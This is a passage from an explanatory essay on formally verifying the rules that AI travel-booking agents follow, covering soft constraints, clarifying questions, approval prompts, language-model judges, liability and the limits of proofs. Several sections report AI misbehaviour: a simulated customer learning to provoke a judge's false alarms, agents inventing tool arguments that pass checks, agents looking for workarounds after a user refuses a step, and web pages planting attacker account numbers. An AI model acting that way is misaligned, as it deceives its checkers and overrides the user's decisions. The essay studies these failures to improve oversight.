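Kumar and Jha suggest template libraries to help domain experts write policies. They also want each term to mean the same thing in every system that uses it. Booking sites, for example, rate hotels on different scales, so a rule of "rating at least 4" written for a five-point scale would accept a hotel rated 5 out of 10.

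Someone also has to set the defaults, and every candidate has their own interests. A booking site that earns a commission gains from defaults that favor expensive hotels. An employer may prefer cheap ones. The company that makes the agent would probably choose one set of defaults for millions of people, most of whom would never look at them. Even the advisory rule depends on which government issues the advisory.

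It helps if a policy states who is responsible for it. Kumar and Jha's example policy for a medical assistant names a clinical safety committee as its authority and requires approval from the medical director and the head of information security, but their travel policy names nobody. In a newer AWS service, described in Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, a language model drafts rules from a company's procedures and records, and the company's teams approve them. This covers a business's habits fairly well because they are written down, but an individual traveler has no such documents.

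Defaults can improve over time. In Kumar and Jha's design, an incident counts as evidence that the specification needs revision. For example, after enough complaints about missed connections, somebody adds a rule about connections. This works only after a harm has happened and someone has reported it, so it is better suited to problems like annoying hotels than to dangers like unsafe routes.

Revising a policy can also introduce errors. In an example from AWS, a policy refuses a discount if the order contains limited editions. An editor adds a condition, so that the policy refuses only if the order also exceeds 200 items. The rule is longer and looks stricter, but an order of 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount. Cedar's analyzer compares the two versions mathematically and reports that the new one permits more, but it can't determine whether the editor wanted that.

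### Use soft constraints for quality

A hotel rated 3.9 is more acceptable than a dangerous city, but hard constraints would exclude both. A soft constraint can be broken, but the solver adds a penalty for each violation and looks for the trip with the lowest total penalty.

In this example, the budget and the advisory rule are hard, which leaves five of the nine trips. The other two requirements are soft. With $p$ for the price of the trip, the solver minimizes

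$$p + w_r\,[\text{rating below 4}] + w_c\,[\text{connection under 60 minutes}]$$

where each bracket is 1 if the condition is true and 0 otherwise. The weights $w_r$ and $w_c$ are in dollars. The table gives the total for three choices of weights, with the lowest in bold.

| Trip | Price | $w_r = 80$, $w_c = 80$ | $w_r = 120$, $w_c = 100$ | $w_r = 120$, $w_c = 200$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 with H1 | 310 | **470** | 530 | 630 |
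| R1 with H2 | 410 | 490 | **510** | 610 |
| R1 with H3 | 550 | 630 | 650 | 750 |
| R3 with H1 | 460 | 540 | 580 | 580 |
| R3 with H2 | 560 | 560 | 560 | **560** |

A weight is the most the traveler would pay to avoid the problem. Moving from H1 to H2 costs 100 dollars more for two nights, so the solver does it only if $w_r$ is above 100. Replacing R1 with the nonstop flight costs 150 dollars more, so the solver does it only if $w_c$ is above 150. Few travelers could name these weights before seeing the prices.

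Even with well-chosen weights, a large enough discount can outweigh any problem. Suppose the advisory rule were also soft, with a weight of 100. In the last column, R2 with H2 would then score 580 and R3 with H2 would score 560. If the airline cut the price of R2 by 30 dollars, the agent would send her through the city under the advisory. If no discount could make an outcome acceptable, the rule against it should be hard.

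A strict order avoids such trades, and most people can rank their wishes more easily than they can put prices on them. The solver first satisfies the most important soft constraint if it can, then the next one among the trips that remain, and compares prices last. If the traveler has only 500 dollars and ranks the connection above the rating, the solver picks R3 with H1 for 460 dollars. If she ranks the rating first, it picks R1 with H2 for 410 dollars.

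Ranking criteria in a strict order works badly when the top criterion is a number to maximize. With a budget of 700 dollars and the rule "highest rating first, then lowest price", the solver would choose H3 over H2. The user would pay 140 dollars more for 0.3 of a rating point, and the solver would make the same choice if the difference were only 0.1.

In a travel planner, soft constraints handle vague wishes better than hard ones because they never rule out every trip. For the same reason, the planner will recommend the least bad trip even when the user would rather stay at home. Soft constraints also can't account for a quality that is missing from the objective.

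### Avoid rules that are too strict

People naturally tighten the rules after a bad stay. Suppose the traveler raises the minimum rating to 4.5 and keeps the budget, connection and advisory rules the same.

| Minimum rating | Trips that satisfy all the rules |
|---|---|
| None | R3 with H1 for 460 dollars, R3 with H2 for 560 dollars |
| 4 | R3 with H2 for 560 dollars |
| 4.5 | None |

Only H3 has a high enough rating. With R1 it costs 550 dollars, but the connection is too short. With R2 it costs 620 and with R3 700, both over budget. The solver returns "unsat", and a difference of 0.2 points, which could easily be noise in the reviews, deprives the traveler of a trip she would have liked.

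The unsat core contains the rating, the budget and the connection rule. With the new minimum rating, she would need 100 dollars more. Someone who looked only at the core might suggest adding 20 dollars to the budget, which would pay for R2 with H3, but the solver would return "unsat" again because R2 passes through the city under the advisory.

Small errors also accumulate. If a policy has 30 rules and each wrongly excludes a random 10% of the acceptable trips, only about 4% of them remain ($0.9^{30} \approx 0.04$). Policies that gain a rule after every incident tend to become too restrictive in this way. When the agent stops finding trips, users may turn off the whole policy, including the parts that protected them.

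Static analysis catches only the extreme cases. AWS says its policy tools look for rules that are overly permissive or restrictive, or that contain conditions nobody can satisfy, such as requiring a customer to be in the gold and platinum tiers at once. The 4.5 minimum has no such defect, since some hotels meet it. It causes a problem only when combined with this week's flights and prices, which aren't part of the policy.

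It is therefore better to test a rule on real cases before adopting it. Greenlight lists the recorded tool calls that a proposed rule would have blocked, much like the replay test that exposed NOMOS's faulty rule about overdue bills. The list doesn't separate good calls from bad ones, so somebody has to read it. A traveler could likewise test a new rule on her past trips. If it would have blocked her three favorite hotels, it is too strict.

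### A revised travel policy

The following policy combines these choices for the traveler with 600 dollars. "Known" means the checker has a value from a source the agent can't edit.

```
policy for one trip, valid for 24 hours
defaults: travel template, version and owner on record

block every tool call that no rule below permits

permit a search if
    it contains only cities, dates, number of guests and prices

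permit booking one flight if
    it matches the requested cities and dates
    and every stop has a known advisory status, checked today
    and no stop is under a do-not-travel advisory
    and (it is nonstop
         or the connection is known and at least 60 minutes)

permit booking one hotel if
    it matches the requested city and dates
    and its rating is known and at least 4 out of 5
    and she can cancel for a full refund until 2 days before arrival

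permit cancelling that hotel while the refund is still full

for every booking:
    everything paid or owed for the trip, less refunds, is at most 600
    the charge equals the price of the booking
    no other reservation, account or saved card changes

book the hotel before the flight

among the trips that qualify, minimize
    price - 100 * (rating - 4)

if no trip qualifies, book nothing and report the conflicting rules
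```

The privacy rule lists what a search may contain, whereas Kumar and Jha list three details to remove. Their version would let the agent send other details, such as her phone number or date of birth. The policy permits cancellation because default deny would otherwise stop the agent from undoing its own booking. The last term of the objective values each tenth of a rating point at 10 dollars, a guess she can change.

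If H2 offers the refundable room for 242 dollars, the policy leaves one of the nine trips, R3 with H2, for 582 dollars. It still doesn't check:

- whether the hotel is clean, quiet or on a safe street, except as far as the guests' ratings reflect it;
- whether those ratings are genuine;
- dangers that no government has issued an advisory about, or an advisory that appears after the booking;
- whether her passport is valid, whether she needs a visa and whether the pilots are about to strike;
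- whether the search left out a better trip;
- whether the agent describes the trip to her truthfully;
- anything else she cares about that neither she nor the author of the defaults thought of, such as a front desk that is still open when her flight lands at midnight.

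## Who decides the matters that the formal rules do not cover?

The revised travel policy has no rule about whether the hotel's front desk will be open when the traveler lands at midnight. The matter still gets decided, because the agent either books that hotel or doesn't. The traveler could decide it by answering a question or approving the booking. A second language model could judge it, or the organization that maintains the rules could add a rule for it. If nobody arranges any of this, the agent decides.

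### Questions before planning

A question helps most before the agent has done work that depends on the answer. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly the benefit declines by removing one piece of information from a task and supplying it at a fixed point during the agent's work. The table gives the share of short tool-use tasks that agents completed in at least one of three attempts. A missing goal means the agent doesn't know what to deliver, and a missing input means it doesn't know which data to use.

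| When the agent gets the information | Missing goal | Missing input |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| After 10% of the work | 78% | 46% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

The goal affects nearly every action, while an agent can sometimes find the right data on its own. For a trip, the agent should ask "beach or city?" before it searches, but "which card?" can wait until payment. The samples are small, so differences of a few points mean little. In the paper's results for code-repair tasks with a missing constraint, an answer after 90% of the work still raised success from 56% to 68%, which contradicts the abstract's claim that any answer after the halfway point is worse than none.

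By default, agents ask questions late or not at all. In 300 sessions with models from late 2025, GPT-5.2 asked a question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, the first question came about halfway through the work.

Instructing a model to ask doesn't solve this. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompted models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. They trained a model with a reward for useful questions instead. With $x$ for the request, $u$ for the user's reply and $y$ for the correct answer, the reward is essentially

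$$\log P(y \mid x, u) - \log P(y \mid x)$$

where a fixed language model supplies the probabilities. "Any other wishes?" earns almost nothing if the reply is "no". A second reward teaches the model when to ask and when to answer directly. The method needs a known correct answer for training, which a real trip doesn't have.

On software tasks, *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that extra questions can waste the user's effort without improving the result. *AM-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on underspecified tasks, estimates that clarification would raise success by only about 3 percentage points and leave compliance with constraints at 30.1%. An agent can ask a good question and then ignore the answer. A checker helps with this problem if the answer is turned into a constraint.

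Questions also work only if the user knows the answers. In *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025), a travel benchmark, the simulated user has a profile with entries such as preferred hotel type, and the agent has to ask the right questions to learn them. Real travelers have no such profile to consult. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, agents could ask ten questions or show plans instead. The best of 14 agent systems produced specifications that admitted about 32% of the acceptable plans, weighted by how much the user cared about them. The original request with one correct trade-off added admitted 54%. The researchers attribute the gap to agents asking about preferences instead of showing plans. An agent should probably ask about dates and passports, but show two or three different trips to learn the user's preferences.

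COBRA, a security system for agents that operate web pages, can question the user as part of planning. Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) explain in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* that a language model writes the plan before the agent sees any untrusted content. The plan may need a security-critical value, such as the account number for a transfer. If neither the request nor an authorized source provides it, COBRA asks the user at that point and trusts her answer for that request only.

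Asking the user early keeps the agent from taking the value from a web page, where an attacker could have put his own account number. None of 33 test attacks on COBRA's handling of such values succeeded, compared with 55% when the researchers switched this protection off. However, COBRA asks only for critical values that the plan requires. A booking plan works without a minimum hotel rating, so COBRA would not ask the traveler with 600 dollars for one.

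### Approval before an irreversible step

Many agents also ask for approval before they pay, send or delete something. *AI Concierge Services*, a blog post by the law firm Morgan Lewis, suggests this for nonrefundable bookings. The traveler would confirm the destination, dates, number of travelers, total price and cancellation terms. In the post's example, a traveler asks for a quiet oceanfront hotel in Naples, and the AI concierge books one in Naples, Florida, even though the flight goes to Rome.

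A confirmation prompt that read "Oceanfront hotel, Naples, two nights, nonrefundable. Book?" might not have prevented this mistake. The prompt is accurate, and the mistake is obvious only when the user compares the hotel with the flight. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes the general point that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action.

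Many users of AI agents don't read approval prompts carefully. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) questioned 16 users, of whom only 3 said they did, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" simply to get rid of the prompts. That sample is small and self-reported, but *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found a similar pattern in 290 incident reports. Inadequate review by the user contributed to 105 of the incidents. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do (some reports belong to both groups). Incident reports don't show how often approval prompts prevented harm, so they can't establish that prompts are useless.

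Agents could ask less often and show more. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in real products show a single raw command, but a few systems ask the user to approve a whole plan instead. For the traveler, that could mean one screen for the entire trip:

> Flight R1 and two nights at H1 cost 310 dollars in total. You didn't mention hotel ratings or connection times, but the hotel is rated 2.1 out of 5 and you have 35 minutes to change planes. The flight is non-refundable.

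She can judge this in a few seconds and has to do so only once. The limits on spending and nonrefundable bookings protect her if she clicks without reading.

If she refuses, the agent should ask why. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents look for another way to proceed after a refusal. This is often useful, but it can feel like overreach if the user objected to the aim rather than the step. If she turns down H1 because of its rating, an agent that knows only that she refused may offer another poorly rated hotel.

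### Language models as judges

Because people don't want to approve everything by hand, some systems let a second language model judge what the formal rules can't express. *PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly this can go. The researchers built a simulated flight-booking service with 20 policies and trained a small language model to pose as a customer and catch the booking agent breaking them.

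Ordinary code checked 16 of the policies, such as the limit on passengers per booking. During training, a language model helped judge the other four, which required the agent to mention available upgrades, suggest a return flight where one was plausible, get explicit confirmation before changing anything, and keep internal pricing codes secret.

Two of the researchers then labelled 208 cases by hand and disagreed on only one. The table compares the judge's verdicts with theirs on the other 207.

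| | People found a violation | People found none |
|---|---|---|
| Judge found a violation | 38 | 121 |
| Judge found none | 4 | 44 |

The judge agreed with the people in 39.6% of cases, while a program that always answered "no violation" would have agreed in 80%. The judge was far more reliable when it found no violation (right 44 times out of 48, or 92%) than when it found one (right 38 times out of 159, or 24%). Anyone who relies on a judge needs to know the error rate for the answer it gave, since the overall rate can be too high or too low for that answer.

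Every violation of the confirmation rule that the judge reported was a false alarm. The booking agent almost never booked or changed anything, so there was usually nothing to confirm. Training made the problem worse. With one method, these reports rose from 133 to 302, and a check written in code confirmed none of them. The simulated customer had apparently learned to provoke the judge's mistakes. The judge had looked dependable in an earlier test because repeated calls gave the same verdict more than 90% of the time, but the violations it reported under this rule were consistently wrong.

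A stronger judge would probably do much better. Mishra and colleagues instead rescored all 20 policies with code, though they acknowledge that code may miss violations that depend on meaning. Code can therefore sometimes check, at least approximately, a condition that seems to need judgment.

Even a rule in code may have no answer yet. In *interwhen*, a system that checks an agent while it works, Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues (2026) let each rule return one of three verdicts:

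- "True" means the record so far satisfies the rule.
- "False" means the record violates it.
- "Unknown" means the record doesn't contain enough information to decide.

One rule requires a shop's agent to refund a cancelled order only to the original payment method. If the record doesn't show how the customer paid, the verdict is "Unknown".

The system intervenes only when a rule returns "False", and it counts an agent as compliant if no rule ever does. This makes sense while the agent is working, because most rules lack data at first. But an agent could finish with several rules still "Unknown" and count as compliant. An "Unknown" verdict should block a payment or a refund.

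### Reporting proved and judged conditions separately

Suppose a solver has proved that a trip meets 16 conditions, and a language model has judged that it meets four more. If each of the model's judgments has a 95% chance of being right and its errors are independent, the chance that all four are right is only about 81% ($0.95^4 \approx 0.81$). A user who is told only that the trip "passed all 20 checks" can't tell which conditions were proved, and may trust the judged ones too much or the proved ones too little.

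The two kinds of result also fail for different reasons. A proof about recorded data is wrong about the trip if the data or the formula is wrong, and an engineer can investigate both. A judge's verdict can change with the wording of a review, and a dishonest hotel can write text to influence the verdict.

A condition should count as proved only if none of its inputs depends on a judgment. If a proof relies on a language model's label of a hotel as "decent", the condition should count as judged. The machine-checked verifiers in *interwhen* also depend on a language model, which extracts some of their inputs. Bhat and colleagues found no extraction errors in about 14,600 tool calls, but tool calls have a fixed format, so the result may not extend to free text such as hotel reviews.

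Suppose someone has since added two conditions to the revised policy, a quiet room and a front desk open at midnight. The agent has to report on them, but they don't block a booking. The report for R3 with a refundable room in H2, the trip the policy selected, could, with invented details about noise, look like this.

| Condition | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Total at most 600 dollars | Satisfied: 582 dollars | Proved from the two payment requests |
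| Nonstop, or at least 60 minutes to change planes | Satisfied: nonstop | Proved from the airline's record |
| Hotel rated at least 4 | Satisfied: 4.3 | Proved from the booking site's record |
| Quiet room | Probably satisfied | Judged by a language model from 60 reviews; people agreed with 85% of its "quiet" verdicts |
| Front desk open at midnight | Undetermined | No source gives the opening hours |
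| Valid passport and visa | Not checked | There is no rule |

The traveler can act on the last three rows by reading a few reviews, calling the hotel about the front desk and looking at her passport. A green check mark for the whole trip would have given her no reason to do any of this.

The row marked "not checked" is useful but cannot be complete, because somebody has to think of a requirement before listing it as missing. A long list would also bring back the problem with approval prompts, so the row should probably contain only the few gaps that most often cause trouble.

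### Turning logs and complaints into rules

The organization that maintains the rules sees many trips, so it can notice gaps that no single traveler would. Suppose several customers complain about missed connections. Someone has to find the records of those trips and work out whether the connection rule was missing, mistranslated or based on wrong flight times. A new rule is needed only if the rule was missing. Software such as AWS Greenlight can draft it, but a person should test it on past bookings and take responsibility for it.

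Bhat and colleagues provide some evidence that this works. On simulated customer service tasks for a telecom company, a small open model completed 32.2% without a checker. Rules generated from the written policy raised this to 42.1%. After the researchers studied a few recorded runs and added rules for what had gone wrong, the model completed 71.1%. In one case, the policy allowed an agent to add "at most 2GB" of mobile data to a customer's plan, but the tasks required exactly 2GB.

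The benchmark determined which version was correct, but a real company's logs can't do that by themselves. If most customers buy 2GB, a rule that requires exactly 2GB fits the records but blocks a customer who wants 1GB. Someone with authority over the policy has to decide whether the pattern is a requirement or a coincidence. Rules fitted to failures on one benchmark may also be less useful elsewhere.

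Rules inferred from past behavior can encode people's oversights as if they were preferences. Suppose a company's records contain 300 approved hotel bookings, 40 of them for hotels rated below 3. A pattern-finding program would infer that the company doesn't care about ratings. But if the approval prompt showed only the name and the price, the employees never made a decision about ratings. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and delivery pressure instead of a preference.

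Records are also silent about rare dangers. If one trip in 1,000 would pass through a city under an advisory, the chance that 500 past trips include none is

$$0.999^{500} \approx 0.61$$

So the company would more likely than not have no example to learn from. If the records have no field for advisories, even 50,000 trips wouldn't help. Meijer adds that by the time an audit of the logs finds a violation, the damage may already have happened.

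An organization can look for some failures before they affect customers. The best simulated customers trained by Mishra and colleagues exposed violations of 11 of the 20 policies when code did the scoring, while a fixed set of scripted conversations exposed one. This method is good for finding written rules that an agent ignores, but it can't reveal a missing rule, because the simulated customer is rewarded only for violations that a check can detect. It also provides little evidence about actual bookings, since over 90% of the booking agent's tool calls were searches.

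### The agent's own common sense

The agent still has to fill some gaps, however many rules it has and questions it asks. If the traveler asks for a hotel "near the conference", the agent has to interpret "near". Asking the traveler every time would be exhausting, and a good guess is often better than a question.

To guess well, the agent has to notice that something is missing, know what people usually want, and recognize when this traveler may be different. It then has to act on its guess even if a cheaper option satisfies every rule. A solver's certificate does not verify any of this, because it would be the same whatever the agent's reason for choosing H2.

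The evidence on whether agents notice gaps in their instructions is discouraging. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark on when agents should hold back, describes earlier work in which agents tended to invent missing tool arguments instead of asking for them. It also describes a study in which ten language models asked too few questions, a problem that grew as conversations got longer. Invented arguments are especially troublesome for a checker because they can be formally valid. If the traveler never gave a departure date and the agent makes up a valid one, the date still passes the check.

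Current models may be better at this than the ones in those studies. But even excellent common sense only covers what most people want. A model may reasonably assume that the traveler wants a private bathroom, but it has no way to infer that she can't climb stairs.

Who should decide depends on the kind of gap and how serious a mistake would be. If the agent can look up a missing fact, such as the front desk's hours, it should. If what's missing is a preference, the agent can guess when the step is reversible and tell the traveler what it assumed, but it should ask before an irreversible step. If a nonrefundable room costs 220 dollars and the guess has a 10% chance of being wrong, the expected loss is up to 22 dollars, which easily justifies a ten-second question. The agent should also list its assumptions in the trip report, marked as guesses.

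### Who pays when a booking follows the rules but is wrong?

A provider that advertises "formally verified bookings" should state which conditions it proves, which sources it relies on and which common concerns it doesn't check. It could say this in terms a traveler can understand, such as "We verify the price, the dates and the hotel's published rating, but not noise or visa requirements." Morgan Lewis warns that a disclaimer is less convincing if the company markets a hands-free assistant while its terms require the traveler to confirm every detail. The firm also notes that the legal risk grows when the assistant describes a booking as meeting the traveler's requirements. A provider with a proof may be tempted to describe bookings that way, even though the proof covers only the requirements that someone formalized.

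A booking made through an AI assistant may involve contracts among a hotel, a booking site, the company that runs the assistant and the company that built the AI. When something goes wrong, each can plausibly blame another. In a post, the law firm Morgan Lewis recommends that these contracts specify for whom the assistant acts, when a recommendation becomes a binding reservation, and who handles refunds and claims. The post cites no court decisions on such bookings, so it is better evidence of what careful lawyers put in a contract than of how a court would rule.

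A contract could assign the cost by the cause of the error:

| Cause | Example | Who should probably pay |
|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | She asked to leave after nine, and the agent booked a flight before nine | The company that runs the assistant |
| Wrong data | The booking site left out the city tax | The booking site |
| Omission of a common requirement | The agent booked the hotel rated 2.1 | The company that runs the assistant |
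| Omission of a personal requirement | She needs a room without carpets and never mentioned it | The traveler |

The booking of the hotel rated 2.1 is the hardest of these cases. The agent stayed within the only limit the traveler gave, and the confirmation described the hotel accurately. But the company could have prevented the problem for all its customers with one default rule, while each traveler would have had to think of that rule herself. That is a good reason to make the company pay, and having to pay would give it an incentive to improve its defaults.

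Typical terms probably lead to the opposite result. According to Morgan Lewis, they often make travelers responsible for reviewing confirmations and limit the company's liability to the amount paid for the service. A provider may also refuse to reimburse someone who approved an accurate confirmation without reading it. Companies can expect many customers to do this, so such an exclusion would shift the cost of most omissions to travelers. The exclusion would be fairer if it applied only when the confirmation displayed the problem prominently, as the screen with the rating of 2.1 does.

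The contract also has to define the remedy. If the traveler leaves H1 on the first night and the only available room nearby costs three times as much, a refund of her 120 dollars leaves her 240 dollars short. Morgan Lewis suggests specifying whether reimbursement covers the difference in price, replacement lodging and ground transportation, and how soon the traveler must report the error. The firm also asks whether she can reach a person for help, which may matter more than the refund if she needs a room late at night.

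## Is formal verification still worth using when the specification is incomplete?

If a provider has to list everything its proofs leave out, a traveler might wonder whether the proofs are worth having. Critics of formal verification have raised similar doubts for decades. Applied to AI agents, their case has three premises:

- A proof is about a model and a specification, and the world can differ from both.
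- In open settings such as travel, the requirements that matter most are the hardest to specify.
- People read "verified" as "safe".

They conclude that verification can mislead people and may even leave them worse off than they would be with no proof. All three premises are at least partly true, but the conclusion holds only in some cases.

### A proof is about a model

The philosopher James Fetzer made the best-known version of this argument in "Program Verification: The Very Idea" (1988). An algorithm is a logical object, so people can prove things about it as they do in mathematics, but a program running on a computer is a physical process, and no proof can guarantee its outcome. At most, a proof can show that the program will meet its specification if the machine behaves as the model describes.

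Critics of formal verification for AI safety use the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, as an example. Engineers used a verification tool to show that the lander's software wouldn't fail because of its own bugs. The proof didn't cover the landing itself, and a defective transistor could still have ended the mission. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and the critics cite an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software, so about 80% would remain even if the software were perfect.

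Fetzer was right that the guarantee is conditional, but it can still be valuable. If half of all space missions fail and software causes a fifth of those failures, eliminating the software failures would lower the failure rate from 50% to 40%.

Some things are also much easier to model accurately than others. A payment request for 582 dollars is already data, so a checker can read the amount without modeling the physical world. Conditions on a hotel's street at night are much harder to model.

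### Where verified software fails

Fetzer's argument doesn't predict how often a proof's assumptions fail in practice. To find out, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months reviewing and testing three research systems that had machine-checked proofs (*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, 2017). The systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, keep copies of the same data on several servers. The servers follow a protocol, a set of rules for keeping the copies consistent when messages arrive late or a server crashes, and programmers often get such protocols wrong.

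The researchers found 16 bugs.

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A server erased its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| Verification tools | 3 | When the prover crashed, another tool reported that the program had passed |
| Specification | 2 | A check that should have tested a photo tested the post about it instead, so it could never fail |
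| Protocol | 0 | |

For comparison, the researchers read a year of bug reports for four unverified systems in real use and found 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing total bug counts, because the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users. But the proofs seem to have worked where they applied, and the verified systems' failures were in the assumptions around the proofs.

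One of the specification bugs is that IronFleet's specification doesn't require the server to ignore duplicate requests. The server does ignore them, because a network can deliver the same request twice. But when Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of code to switch this feature off, the program still passed verification. In a booking system, the same omission could let a program charge a traveler twice for one hotel. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and didn't consider it a bug, because their definition of correct behaviour didn't include handling each request exactly once.

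Fonseca and colleagues explain the lack of protocol bugs by noting that a bug remains only if a programmer makes an error and the specification or the verifier misses it. If programmers get one function in ten wrong and verification misses one error in five, one function in 50 will still be wrong. This calculation assumes that the mistakes are independent, which is doubtful if one language model writes both the program and the specification.

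*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), a newer study of the same kind, describes 13 vulnerabilities that escaped verification in two cryptographic libraries, libcrux and hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code, and one of these caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in the verified specifications and proofs, such as a wrong constant in a specification.

Kobeissi's company is in a public dispute with Cryspen, which makes libcrux. Bhargavan, who works at Cryspen, wrote in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026) that nobody had yet found a bug in libcrux's verified code. Kobeissi disputes this. But Bhargavan's account of an older library, HACL\*, shows much the same pattern. In nine years of use, its developers twice found errors in the specifications. More often, users found bugs in the 1,800 lines of unverified support code, about 1% of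 the generated library.

Code written by AI agents may follow this pattern too. Vaughan (2026) summarizes a July 2026 paper by Tobias Philipp in which a coding agent checked its work with a prover after every edit. Supervising the agent took 20 to 40 times less effort than verifying the code by hand, but several critical defects remained despite the proof.

For a booking agent, the unverified support code includes the adapter that reports prices and the code that sends payments. An engineer with a limited testing budget should probably test that code first.

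### What matters most is hard to specify

According to Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist*, the most useful formal specifications tend to be mathematically simple, easy to reason about, and clear about what is inside and outside the system. A 600-dollar budget has all three properties, but "a pleasant hotel in a safe area" has none. Keles observes that most programs also lack a formal specification, and that most don't even have an informal one.

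*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes a way to get strong guarantees even for powerful AI systems. It requires three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world;
- a safety specification, which describes which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

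The proposal considers a range of safety specifications, from none at all to one that covers everything people might want in every situation. For the reasons given earlier, nobody is likely to write such a complete specification for a trip, let alone for the world. The proposal is much more plausible for narrower specifications.

Critics of using formal verification on DNA synthesis machines object that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating its effects on a whole human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Defenders reply that the specification could be narrower, requiring for example that the machine cannot produce certain known pathogens.

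The travel policy likewise replaces "dangerous city" with "city under a do-not-travel advisory". The lists of known pathogens and travel advisories both leave out dangers that nobody has identified yet. Still, a machine that can't make any known pathogen is much safer than one that can make all of them.

A partial specification is useful because it rules out a class of failures in every case the model covers. For example, the budget cap holds for fares that no airline has offered yet and against malicious text that nobody has written yet. It holds even though the policy has no rule about noise.

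Writing a partial specification also exposes mistakes and disagreements. Byron Cook, who founded the automated reasoning group at AWS, told Software Engineering Daily (2026) that companies fairly often discover errors in their own policies after formalizing them, because a customer gets an answer that can't be right. He also cites building codes from different years that contradict each other. Someone then has to decide which rule applies, which is useful even without a proof.

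This benefit has limits too. Someone who formalizes the rule about connections has to consider nonstop flights, but the rule gives them no reason to think of travel advisories.

### Testing has a similar gap

A company that gives up on proofs will presumably test its agent instead. But testing also requires someone to decide which results are right. If nobody thinks of hotel ratings, no automated test will check them, and an agent that books a hotel rated 2.1 will pass.

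Tests also cover only the cases that someone runs. If an agent exceeds the budget on a random one in 10,000 trips, 1,000 tests have about a 90% chance of missing the problem.

A proof of the budget rule would cover every trip, including the one an attacker would look for.

Testing does have two advantages. It can run the real system, including the adapter and the booking site, so it can find bugs in code the proof doesn't cover. It also lets a person judge a result after seeing it. A tester who watches the agent book H1 may notice its rating of 2.1 without having thought of a rule about ratings, whereas someone writing a specification has to think of the rule in advance.

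Proofs and tests miss different things, so it makes sense to use both. Fonseca and colleagues built PK, a testing toolkit that focuses on the unverified parts and can detect 13 of the 16 bugs they had found. It also tests specifications by disabling random pieces of code and checking whether the program still passes verification. On three functions in IronFleet, it needed an average of 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts to disable duplicate handling in a way that still passed.

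An engineer could try something similar with a booking agent. If the agent usually avoids badly rated hotels, the engineer could turn off that behavior and see whether the checker rejects the resulting bookings. If it doesn't, the traveler has been relying on the agent's judgment to avoid bad hotels.

### When does the word "verified" do harm?

The dispute over libcrux began partly with its marketing. In *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026), Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software, wrote that Cryspen described the library as formally verified and as offering "the highest level of assurance". Symbolic Software took this to mean that the library is safe to use and free of bugs. Bhargavan replied that using formal verification doesn't mean having no bugs, that Cryspen always explains the limits to its customers, and that it was revising its documentation to make those limits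 clearer.

If specialists can argue about what "verified" covers, a traveler who sees a green check mark on her phone can easily misunderstand it. Still, one dispute between two companies is weak evidence of how people generally understand the word.

Whether the misunderstanding makes her worse off depends on how it changes her behaviour. Suppose an agent would propose 100 bad trips to a group of travelers. Forty break a rule the checker enforces, and the other 60 have a fault no rule covers. Travelers who review the trips themselves catch half of each kind.

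| Situation | Bad trips that get booked |
|---|---|
| No checker, and travelers look over every trip | 50 |
| A checker, and travelers look as carefully as before | 30 |
| A checker, and travelers stop looking | 60 |

The critics are right in the last row, where the proofs were correct but the travelers still ended up worse off. The checker helps as long as the travelers catch more than 10 of the 60 remaining bad trips. The result also depends on how much the checker covers. If its rules covered 60 of the 100 bad trips, only 40 would get booked even if nobody looked at them.

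These numbers are invented, and in them a noisy room counts as much as a dangerous city. But the example illustrates how a provider could make verification less misleading by covering more of the common failures and telling travelers which ones to keep looking for. Dropping the proofs would also remove the misleading label, but travelers would then have to catch the other 40 bad trips themselves.

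### What AI changes

Cost was long the most practical objection to formal verification. According to Communications of the ACM, Tony Hoare, a pioneer of program proofs, partly retracted his original vision in 1995, writing that the world didn't suffer much from the problems this research was meant to solve. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that for most systems, the bugs cost less than the proofs that would prevent them, and that users, not developers, bear much of the cost of bugs. He expects AI to make verification mainstream because language models are getting better at writing proofs.

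Graciolli and Amin argue in *You Don't Know Jack About Formal Verification* (2026) that AI is eliminating the effort of writing proofs, so developers can prove mathematically that critical business rules hold instead of just testing them.

"Eliminating" is probably too strong. *AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* compares models from Anthropic and OpenAI, up to April 2026, on 20 programming tasks. The models' code passed the tests 75 to 95 percentage points more often than the models completed a proof. The sample is small, and stronger models have appeared since. Experts can also get much better results from the models than a single attempt shows. Cook describes specialists who now run thousands of proof searches at once, which he estimates makes them about 1,000 times as productive.

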